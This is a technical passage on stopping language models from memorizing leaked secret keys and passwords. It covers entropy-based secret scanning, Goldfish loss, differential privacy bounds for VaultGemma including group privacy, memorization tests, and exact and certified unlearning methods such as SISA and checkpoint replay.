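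Such rules don't help with a database password or a key for a company's internal service. For these, scanners look for telltale words nearby, such as "password" or "secret", and measure how varied the string's characters are:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. This quantity is also called entropy, but it depends only on the string, not on how someone chose it. The string "abcdefgh" is easy to guess, yet it scores 3 bits, the maximum for eight characters, and "password" scores 2.75.

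Any threshold on H therefore produces errors in both directions. A low threshold flags checksums, embedded images and the 40-digit identifiers that the version-control program Git gives to saved changes, while a high one misses most passwords that people make up. Zhao and colleagues computed H separately for every stretch of eight characters, because a string can score high overall and still contain a repetitive part. The same check can help a scanner ignore dummy keys made of a real prefix followed by a row of x's.

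Some scanners also send a suspected key to the provider to see whether it works. If the provider accepts it, the key is real. A rejection is less conclusive, because the owner may have revoked the key or the service may only answer requests from inside the company. A developer cleaning training data can probably skip this step, because a false alarm only removes a harmless string from the data and doesn't take an engineer an hour to investigate.

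Once the scanner has recognized a key in one file, a second, exact search can find the same string in all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner misses each copy of a key with a probability of 10%, independently of the other copies. It would then find all 20 copies of a key only 12% of the time. With the second search, copies remain only if the scanner misses all 20, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. In reality the errors are not independent, and a scanner with no rule for a key's format may well miss every copy.

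### Copies in another form

An exact search also misses copies that differ from the original. Programmers split long strings over two lines of code. Web addresses and some file formats replace certain characters with codes. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, converts every three bytes into four characters, so the same key can take three forms, depending on where it starts in the data. In a compressed file, the key has no fixed form to search for.

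A model can still memorize a key from copies that the scanner misses. Shilov and colleagues (2026) cut planted passages into pieces of 20 tokens and put one random token between the pieces. Each such copy contributed 0.83 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and with ten random tokens in each gap it still contributed 0.70 times as much. When the pieces were scattered separately through the data, the figure was 0.48, so the model was joining the pieces across the gaps. A key split by a quotation mark, a plus sign and a line break is a similar case.

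A developer can also search for the split, escaped and Base64 forms of a known key, and each form added to the search lets it find copies it would otherwise miss.

### Why nobody can prove that a scan found everything

If a scan found every copy of the key in every form, the key would in effect never have entered training. The guarantee for keys that never entered training would then apply, with the same conditions on placeholders and starting weights.

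A scanner can't be guaranteed to find every unreported key, because whether a string opens an account depends on some server's records, and the scanner has only the text. Even a broad rule, such as replacing every long run of mixed letters and digits, would miss some strong keys. For example, many cryptocurrency wallets have a recovery phrase that contains 128 random bits but consists of twelve common words from a list of 2,048.

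The problem is easier when an owner reports a particular key, since the developer then knows what to look for. Wei and colleagues faced a similar problem with Hubble, because they had to remove any copies of their planted passages already in the web text to know exactly how often each passage occurred. They indexed the 500-billion-token dataset for fast exact-match searches, looked for large overlaps with their longer passages, and deleted 7,540 documents. They then checked the matches by hand and found few mistakes, but this check could only reveal wrongly deleted documents, not copies that the search missed.

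For a known key, a developer can prove that the dataset doesn't contain that exact string or any of a fixed list of its encodings. Anyone with the same dataset can repeat the search. But the list can never cover every possible form of the key, because training data includes programs, and a program may assemble the key when it runs. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will print a given string.

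### What developers document

Outsiders can rarely check how a developer cleaned its data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Apertus* that developers who publish a model's weights often reveal very little about the training data beyond its size. Their own two models, from a Swiss public project, are an exception, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The team reports that it removed personally identifiable information, used only code with permissive licenses, and excluded websites that had opted out by January 2025, even from older copies of the web. It also released the programs that rebuild the dataset, so the owner of a key could rebuild it and search for the key.

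A filter for personal information, such as email addresses, may miss keys, because the key to a company's server may not identify anyone. A dataset's description can also suggest more cleaning than its makers did. The public code collection in which Chu and colleagues found so much sensitive text was a "cleaned" selection of GitHub files.

### Training that skips some tokens

Developers can also change the training itself so that a model is less likely to memorize whatever the cleaning missed. The *Goldfish loss*, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

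loss = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 if token i is skipped and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. Skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the token at each skipped position, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

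Training must skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model would learn from one copy what it skipped in another. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a hash of the preceding 13 tokens and skip the next token if the hash falls below a threshold. They trained a model with seven billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when it skipped a quarter of the tokens.

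The Apertus models use a milder version, which skips 2% of tokens and hashes the preceding 50. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares models with up to eight billion weights, trained with and without a Goldfish loss that skipped 2% of tokens. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book passage and scored its next 500 tokens against the original, with 1 being a perfect match. After 128 exposures, the largest model trained without Goldfish loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

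A key is much shorter than 500 tokens, so it may contain no skipped token at all:

| | Skipping 2% of tokens | Skipping 25% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tokens in a 500-token passage, on average | 10 | 125 |
| Chance that the passage has none | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Skipped tokens in a 30-token key, on average | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Chance that the key has none | 55% | 0.02% |

At the Apertus setting, more than half of all 30-token keys would have every token counted in the training loss. If one token of a 128-bit key is left out, that token holds about four bits, so someone who has the rest needs at most about 20 guesses to find it.

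The protection is weaker still for a key pasted into different files. Because the 50-token window is longer than a 30-token key, which of the key's tokens the model skips always depends partly on the code before the key, and that code differs from file to file. If the model skips a token in one file, it will almost certainly train on that token in the next. The chance that it skips a given token in all ten of ten unrelated files is 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷.

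Hans and colleagues' shorter window works better here. From the fourteenth token of the key onward, the preceding 13 tokens all belong to the key itself, so training skips the same tokens in every file. If it skips a quarter of them, the model never learns to predict about four of the last 17 tokens. A thief would then have to guess roughly 18 bits, which takes up to some 300,000 attempts. A service that limits login attempts could block this, but a fast automated search could get through them all. Hans and colleagues also found that tests for whether a text was in the training data still worked on Goldfish models and were only slightly less accurate.

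## What does differential privacy promise about a single key?

A developer who has cleaned the training data can't know how many keys the cleaning missed. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one piece of data, so the developer doesn't have to know which pieces contain keys.

Let D and D′ be two training datasets that differ in a single piece, the *privacy unit*. For VaultGemma, a small language model that Google released in September 2025, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A training method is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible weights,

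P(training on D gives weights in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives weights in S) + δ

VaultGemma's guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding or removing one sequence changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 7.4, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare outcomes whose probability changes by more than this factor. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) explains that methods using bell-curve noise usually need this allowance.

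Certified unlearning uses the same inequality to compare an edited model with a retrained one. In differential privacy, the inequality compares two ordinary training runs, so the guarantee covers every sequence at once and nothing has to be removed afterwards.

### How private training works

The standard method is *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training works out how the weights should change to lower the loss on a whole batch, while DP-SGD does this separately for each sequence. Each sequence's result is its *gradient*, a list with one number per weight. The gradient's length measures how large those numbers are overall.

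The program then *clips* each gradient g to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. A random key is hard to predict, so it may produce an unusually long gradient, but clipping limits how far it can move the weights to the same maximum as for any other sequence.

Next, the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size L:

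update = (1/L) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise with standard deviation σC)

VaultGemma was trained with σ = 0.614, so the noise for each of the model's billion weights had a standard deviation of 0.614 C, while one sequence could change the entire list by a length of at most C. The noise and the sequence's effect are both tiny after division by the batch size, about 518,000 sequences. A pattern that most of the sequences share, such as a rule of grammar, adds up across the batch and survives the noise.

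Finally, a program called an *accountant* adds up the privacy lost over all the steps and calculates ε for a chosen δ. The total depends on the noise, the number of steps and the probability that a sequence enters a given batch. VaultGemma's 100,000 batches contained about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times its 13-trillion-token dataset, so an average sequence appeared in about four batches. A sequence's effect is harder to detect for an attacker who doesn't know which batches contained it.

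The accounting is valid only if the program chooses its batches at random. In *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the team first loaded data in uniform batches and then switched to random sampling, which gave the best guarantee for the least noise. Random batches vary in size, so the program pads the small ones and trims the large ones.

### What an earlier stage memorized

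The two training runs in the definition start from the same weights. If earlier training already stored the key in those weights, both finished models can reproduce it even though the inequality holds.

This matters because developers often apply DP-SGD only to fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than private pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, warn that this can create "a false sense of security", since the guarantee covers the fine-tuning data and leaves the much larger pretraining dataset exposed. A developer who finds a key in a finished model can't remove it by switching to DP-SGD. (Some unlearning methods add noise to a finished model, but they need a proof of their own.)

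VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy from the first step, but Google reused a tokenizer it had built for earlier models without differential privacy. This is probably harmless for keys, because a random key is unlikely to have its own token.

### The chance of guessing a key

Suppose a random 128-bit key K appears in exactly one training sequence. Let D_k be the dataset in which that key has the value k, and let D₀ be the same dataset with the whole sequence blanked out. An attacker takes the finished weights, does anything at all with them, and ends with a guess G. Choose S to be the set of weights that lead this attacker to guess k. The definition then gives

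P(G = k after training on D_k) ≤ e^ε · P(G = k after training on D₀) + δ

Now average both sides over the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A model trained on D₀ is the same whatever the key was, so its probabilities of leading to each possible guess add up to at most one, and their average is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Therefore

P(G = K) ≤ e^ε · 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ

Liu and colleagues credit this form of the bound to Cohen and others. The bound holds against an attacker who has the weights and unlimited computing power, so Google could publish VaultGemma's weights without weakening it.

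With VaultGemma's figures, the first term is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and the second, δ, is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so δ is effectively the whole bound. The attacker's chance is at most about 1 in 9 billion, roughly the chance of guessing a random 33-bit key in one try.

Against an attacker who can keep guessing, though, the guarantee is much stronger than the protection a 33-bit key would give. With q guesses the first term grows to q · e^ε · 2⁻¹²⁸, but δ stays the same. After a trillion guesses the bound is still 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas that many guesses would cover all the 33-bit keys more than a hundred times over. One can think of δ as a limit on the chance that a training run produces a model that reveals the key. This chance does add up over different keys, so for a million keys, each in its own sequence, the chance that at least one leaks is at most about 1 in 9,000.

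### A tighter bound for random keys

The pair (2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) is only one description of VaultGemma's training run, which also satisfies the definition for larger values of ε, usually with smaller values of δ. For a 128-bit key, a larger ε adds almost nothing to the bound, because even at ε = 40 the first term is below 10⁻²¹. A developer mainly concerned with keys would do better to publish δ for an ε of that size.

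Stock and colleagues avoid δ altogether. They use *Rényi differential privacy*, which limits a kind of average of the ratio between the two runs' probabilities instead of allowing exceptions to a fixed factor. It has two parameters, an order α above 1 and a limit d. If p₀ is the chance of guessing the secret without having trained on it, the chance after training is at most

(e^d · p₀)^((α − 1)/α)

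If α is 10 and d is 3, for example, the limit for a 128-bit key is about 2⁻¹¹¹, so the model reveals at most 17 bits. The accountant can calculate d for many values of α and use whichever gives the lowest limit.

The formula also shows why a noise level too low for some purposes can still protect keys. Stock and colleagues describe training runs in which an attacker who already has a string could tell whether the model trained on it, but an attacker without the string would have great difficulty extracting it.

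They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text containing an invented credit card number of 16 random digits. Without noise or clipping in training, the model assigned the correct number a probability of 67%. With DP-SGD the leakage was negligible, so they made the test more sensitive by sampling the sentence with the number up to 280 times as often as the others. Even then, with the weakest noise they tried, their method could not recover the full number.

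### Passwords need a smaller ε

People choose some passwords far more often than others, and for a popular password the first term of the bound matters.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, calculated how small ε must be for different secrets. They measured an attacker's advantage as

advantage = (chance with the model − chance without it) / (1 − chance without it)

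and asked which ε keeps it below 5% at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a random nine-digit number, any ε up to 17.8 is enough. For nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves, ε has to be 0.25 or less, because "123456789" is so common. Names in the emails of Enron employees fell in between, at 2.37. By the same formula, leaving δ aside, a random 128-bit key would be safe up to an ε of about 85.

A developer who tests differentially private training only with random canaries will therefore underestimate the risk to passwords. By this standard, VaultGemma's ε is low enough for any random key but eight times too high for the most common passwords.

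### When several sequences contain the key

All of this assumes the key appears in only one sequence. Swanberg and colleagues note that the usual guarantee breaks down when records are correlated, and copies of the same key are an extreme case.

The definition does give a weaker guarantee for a group of k sequences. Blank them out one at a time, and let Pⱼ be the attacker's chance of success when j of them still contain the key. Each step follows the definition:

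P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ

P₂ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

After k steps, ε has become kε and δ has become

δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This is called *group privacy*. At ε = 2, each additional copy multiplies the δ term by about 7.4:

| Sequences containing the key | ε for the group | δ for the group | Limit on the attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 9 billion |
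| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 1 in 120 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | About 1 in 2 |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 | None |

At 13 copies the formula allows a probability above one, so it promises nothing.

A key can appear in several training sequences even if its owner published it only once. Google sampled documents for VaultGemma's training mixture by quality, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues say a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. They count the repeats as separate privacy units, so the guaranteed limit for a key in a single file may be 1 in 48,000 rather than 1 in 9 billion. A long file that uses the key in several places adds more sequences.

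The true risk is probably much lower than the table suggests. The formula has to hold for every private training method, so it uses only the final ε and δ. By the estimate above, each of VaultGemma's sequences appeared in about four batches out of 100,000, and two particular copies would share a batch in about one training run in 6,000. A privacy calculation based directly on the noise, batch size and number of steps could take this into account. Privacy calculations also usually assume that the attacker saw every update during training, but a real attacker has only the final weights. Until somebody calculates a tighter bound, though, a key with 13 copies has no proven protection.

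### Testing VaultGemma for memorization

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches, which they defined as differing by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy had memorized a measurable share.

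The rate for passages sampled this way is therefore very probably below 3 in a million. But most passages in a large dataset occur only once or a few times, and models rarely memorize those even without differential privacy.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) uses passages chosen because models are more likely to memorize them. Each of the 14,460 passages is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile. The first half of each passage has only one continuation anywhere in the Pile, and the second half is not merely repetitive.

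| Model | Exact matches, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact matches, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion weights, private) | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not tested |

In one case, the prompt contained the first half of a 40-digit hexadecimal SHA-1 hash, and VaultGemma completed the second half correctly. Those 20 digits amount to 80 bits, so a model that had never seen the hash would have had about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of guessing them. VaultGemma had therefore memorized the hash, which looks much like a key.

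### Why the result doesn't break the guarantee

Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover what they tested. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and some may occur hundreds of times in Google's larger dataset. If Google sampled each of five copies seven times, the passage would be in 35 sequences, far too many for the group bound to guarantee anything. To contradict the guarantee, someone would have to extract a random string that was in only one sequence. Even one success would be strong evidence of a mistake in the training program, since the bound puts its chance at about 1 in 9 billion.

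The model may also have guessed some of the passages in the 7.6%. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that an exact completion is evidence of memorization only if the model completes comparable unseen text much less often. They tested OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights, on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages, and it completed unseen endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data. Longer endings are harder to guess, but Diwan and colleagues had no unseen passages for comparison. In Carlini, Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages even though it hadn't been trained on the Pile. The two sets of passages differ, so one can't subtract 6% from 7.6%, but guessing may account for a good part of the 7.6%.

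It's also hard to tell how much of the gap between the models is due to differential privacy. Gemma 2 has the same training data as VaultGemma but twice as many weights, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 is about the same size but has different training data. A fair comparison would need a non-private model with VaultGemma's size, data and number of training steps.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people. As they acknowledge, this isn't evidence of memorization, because they couldn't check the training data.

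### What private training costs

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
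| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma beat GPT-2 on three of the six tests they share and lost on the other three. It trailed Gemma 3 most in general knowledge.

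That deficit follows from the guarantee, because DP-SGD can't distinguish a rare fact from a key and so limits what the model learns about either. Sinha and McKenna say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally learn a fact that occurs in many sequences.

A model trained with differential privacy may need to see a fact many times to learn it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 total appearances. The group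 bound can therefore be very pessimistic, since it would have given no useful guarantee long before 60 copies. But this was a small experiment, and VaultGemma's much larger batches let it learn from weaker signals.

A model that hasn't learned a fact may also make one up. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data ended before anyone had written those articles.

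Private fine-tuning starts from a model that already has general knowledge, so it loses less performance than private training from scratch. Stock and colleagues' privately fine-tuned GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 45, compared with 38 without privacy. Learning new facts was still difficult. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on articles about recent AI products. Without privacy, its accuracy on those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With privacy at ε = 8, its accuracy was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

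Differential privacy also requires more computing power. The noise matters less in a larger batch, so Sinha and McKenna recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than one would use without privacy. VaultGemma's training ran on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips, and the team shortened its sequences to 1,024 tokens to make the large batches feasible.

Google described VaultGemma on its model card as the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy at the time of its release. A year later, it was the only privately pretrained model in Ramesh and colleagues' comparison, and no larger one seems to have appeared. Recent work has concentrated on fine-tuning with differential privacy. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this to a code-completion model that learns from a user's or project's private code, where unpublished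 keys are a particular concern. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to fine-tune models on their own data.

### Larger privacy units

A developer can choose a larger unit than one sequence, such as everything that one person contributed, which is called *user-level* privacy. The training program combines the gradients from all of that person's text in a batch and clips the result to length C, so a key in a thousand of their files has no more influence on the update than a key in one. Sinha and McKenna consider this the better choice when it's clear which data belongs to which user. For example, a company could use user-level privacy when it fine-tunes a model on its employees' code.

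Web text rarely comes with such a record. Even if it did, other people's copies of the project may also contain a programmer's key, and each of those people would count as a separate user. The group bound would then depend on the number of people instead of the number of sequences. Larger units also reduce how much the model can learn from each contributor, so a developer needs data from more people to train an equally useful model.

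The ideal unit for a key would be every sequence that contains it, but to define that unit, the developer would have to find all the copies, and could then redact them. Grouping similar files into one unit would cover copied projects without anyone having to recognize the key. Like deduplication, it would miss a key pasted into unrelated files. Deduplication and secret scanning are still worth doing before private training, because every copy they remove strengthens the guarantee for those that remain.

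## Can training be redone as if the key had never been there?

Differential privacy protects a key only if the developer applied it from the start of training. When a developer finds a key in an ordinary finished model, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the key.

Full retraining starts from new random weights and repeats every stage, using data from which the developer has removed every copy of the key. The new weights then don't help anyone guess the key. But removing one line of code this way takes as much computing power as removing a million files. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) test eleven unlearning methods against a retrained model, but they use that model only for comparison and consider it impractical in practice.

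Retraining is more realistic when the developer is about to train a new model anyway. Leaving a reported key out of the new model's data takes almost no extra work, and one training run can exclude the keys of every owner who has complained by then, but the old model still contains them in the meantime.

### Training separate models on separate data

A developer can reduce the compute needed for later retraining by preparing for it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed *SISA* ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"). The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training, so a file in one shard can't affect the weights of models trained on the other shards.

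The developer also divides each shard into slices. Each model trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. All the models answer each query, and the system combines their answers by voting or averaging.

To delete a file, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved before the file's slice was added and repeats only the training of that shard's model from there. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this takes 1/510 of the full training if the file is in the last slice of its shard, and about 1/30 on average if the file is equally likely to be in any slice. Deleting a key with many copies takes more retraining, because five randomly scattered copies affect 4.5 of the 20 shards on average, and 20 copies affect about 13.

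Bourtoule and colleagues tested this arrangement on image and shopping data. For eight deletion requests on the shopping data, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points. But the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train the pretrained model, so it can't ensure that a key in that data has been removed.

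A language model would probably perform worse in the same way if each part were trained on only a twentieth of the text. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) considers SISA impractical for language models because storing the checkpoints takes too much space and running every model for each query takes too much computation.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to ask the developer to delete. A language-model developer could put all public code into a few shards, for example, but then only the models trained on those shards would learn much programming.

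### Keeping private data in removable parts

Newer methods leave a pretrained model unchanged and train small added parts on private data. One such part is an *adapter*, a set of extra weights.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains a different layer of a model such as Llama on each new slice of data, keeping the other layers fixed. Deleting a file therefore affects only the layers trained on its slice and later ones. The method also trains several copies of the model with the slices in different orders, which makes it more likely that at least one copy was trained on the affected slice late and needs little repair.

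Abdullah X describes two related approaches. LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts, so that a deletion affects only one of them. Muresanu and colleagues put examples in the model's input instead of fine-tuning on them, which makes the examples easy to delete. But until the developer deletes an example, the model can copy any key in it.

These designs have drawbacks. Al Mahmud and colleagues describe an adapter method for recommendation systems that answers queries as fast as an ordinary model but generalizes poorly, needs a lot of memory and doesn't scale well to large datasets. The layer-by-layer method explicitly assumes that deletion requests concern only the private fine-tuning data. It may suit a company that fine-tunes a model on its own code, but it doesn't help with a key from the pretraining data.

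### Replaying a recorded training run

Abdullah X's checkpoint replay keeps a single model and ordinary training, but records the run in enough detail to repeat it.

Training programs often process several small batches before each weight update. For each batch, the replay system records which examples it contained and in what order, the random seed, the learning rate, the update it contributed to, and whether it was the last batch before that update. In a training run for a model with 2.8 billion weights, this log took about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

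When a deletion request arrives, the program finds the first weight update that used a deleted example and loads the latest checkpoint from before it. It then makes a copy of the dataset without the deleted examples and follows the recorded plan from that checkpoint. Wherever the plan calls for a deleted example, the program inserts a fixed dummy text whose weight in the loss is zero:

batch loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢ, with wᵢ = 0 for a dummy and 1 for any other example

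The dummy keeps the batch the same size but adds nothing to the loss. The formula uses a sum because an average would change the influence of the remaining examples. If a batch of four lost one example, each of the other three would count for a third of the average instead of a quarter. When an update has no examples left, the program skips it, because the optimizer also uses earlier gradients and could still move the weights.

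Comparing two runs proves exactness. One reads the full dataset but ignores the deleted examples, and the other reads the dataset without them. Both start from the same checkpoint and receive the same numbers at every step, and the hardware always computes the same result from the same numbers. Their weights must therefore match after the first step and every later one.

Abdullah X checked this by running both versions. With 1,013 of 20,256 examples deleted, the two runs of Pythia 2.8B matched bit for bit, including the optimizer state. Two runs of a Llama model with about 1.5 billion weights also matched exactly with 400 of 4,000 examples deleted. The two versions shared most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the shared part.

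On a smaller Pythia model, he also tried removing the deleted examples from their batches, and regrouping the remaining examples into new batches. Both are legitimate ways to train without the deleted data, but they gave different weights from the replay, so neither can serve as a bit-for-bit check on it.

If the checkpoint predates every copy of the key and the deletion request covers all of them, the replayed weights do not depend on the key. But the tests did not show a memorized string disappearing. The Llama model scored almost the same on the 400 deleted examples before and after deletion, and Abdullah X had not measured how much the model had learned from them.

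The method needs the log and a checkpoint from before the first copy of the key, so it can't help with an existing model that lacks either. All the tests ran on a single graphics processor with fixed software. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, which makes the order of additions much harder to reproduce. The tests also started from finished Pythia and Llama models, so the replay could delete only examples from the later training, not from the original pretraining data. Confirming from outside that a developer ran the replay is a separate problem.

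### How much training has to be replayed

Replay saves time only if the first copy of the key appears late in training. Suppose one pass over the data has T positions, and m of them, chosen at random, contain the key. The m positions divide the rest of the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the first copy appears on average at position

(T + 1)/(m + 1)

Even with a checkpoint right before that position, the developer has to replay about m/(m + 1) of the run:

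| Positions with the key | Average share of training before the first one | Average share to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 203 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A developer who processes several requests together has to count the copies of all the keys. Repeated passes over the data also increase the amount of training that has to be redone. If training uses every file once in each of four passes, a single file first appears, on average, one eighth of the way through the run, so the developer has to redo an average of 87.5% of the run.

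In the Pythia 2.8B test, the first deleted example appeared almost at the start of training, and the replay took 3,136 seconds, versus 3,183 for the original run. When the deleted examples were all near the end of the smaller Pythia run, the program had to repeat only 41% of the weight updates.

A developer could therefore reduce the compute needed for deletion by placing risky files late in training, but Hubble recommends placing them early because models memorize late text more strongly. Replay suits a key that came from a dataset the developer added near the end, such as a company's own code. For a key that programmers have copied across the web, replay takes about as much compute as full retraining.

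### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning starts from the trained model and aims to make it provably close to one retrained without the deleted data. An early method by Guo and colleagues estimates how deleting the data would change the weights, applies that change in one step, and adds noise to hide the remaining error.

Imagine a model with a single weight w, trained to the lowest point of its loss. Let g be the slope of the deleted example's loss at that point, and h the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. Without the deleted example, the lowest point would be at about

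w + g/h

This is exact if the loss curve is a parabola, and a good estimate for other simple bowl shapes. But a neural network's loss can have many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one. Bourtoule and colleagues note that for more complex models, Guo and colleagues relied on layers trained either with differential privacy or on public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Noise is necessary because, as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) points out, a limit on the distance between two models' weights doesn't directly limit how much their predictions differ. If the weights are at most a distance d apart, adding bell-curve noise to both gives an (ε, δ) guarantee when the noise in each weight has standard deviation

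σ = d · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε up to 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 4.8 times d. The guarantee then covers anything an attacker can compute from the weights.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, found a method that works for a loss of any shape. It first clips the list of weights x to a maximum length C₀, as DP-SGD does with gradients, and then trains on the retain set for T steps:

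new x = x − γ · (clipped gradient + λx) + noise

Here γ is the learning rate and λ pulls the weights toward zero. The gradient's maximum length is C₁.

Now imagine applying the same steps to a model retrained without the key. After the first clipping, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. The clipped gradients can't push them much further apart, and the noise gradually hides the difference between them. With λ = 0, the proof requires noise of

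σ = 3 · √(ln(1/δ)) · (C₀ + C₁γT) / (ε√T)

Afterwards, the developer can train the model normally on the retain set without weakening the guarantee, provided no copy of the key remains there.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the forget set, so a key with 13 copies gets the same protection as a key with one, but VaultGemma's group bound guarantees nothing for 13 copies. Koloskova and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, by training new final layers on top of a fixed, publicly pretrained network. Their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes over the data, compared with 34 for retraining. A model trained with DP-SGD never exceeded 20% in 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee.

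### Why the noise is a problem for large models

Koloskova and colleagues tested two complete networks, which had only about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In one run with the larger network, clipping reduced the weight vector to a norm of at most 20, and each step then added noise with a norm of about 35. Accuracy fell almost to zero within 30 steps, then recovered during ordinary training. The noise's norm grows with the square root of the number of weights, which the researchers name as an obstacle to scaling.

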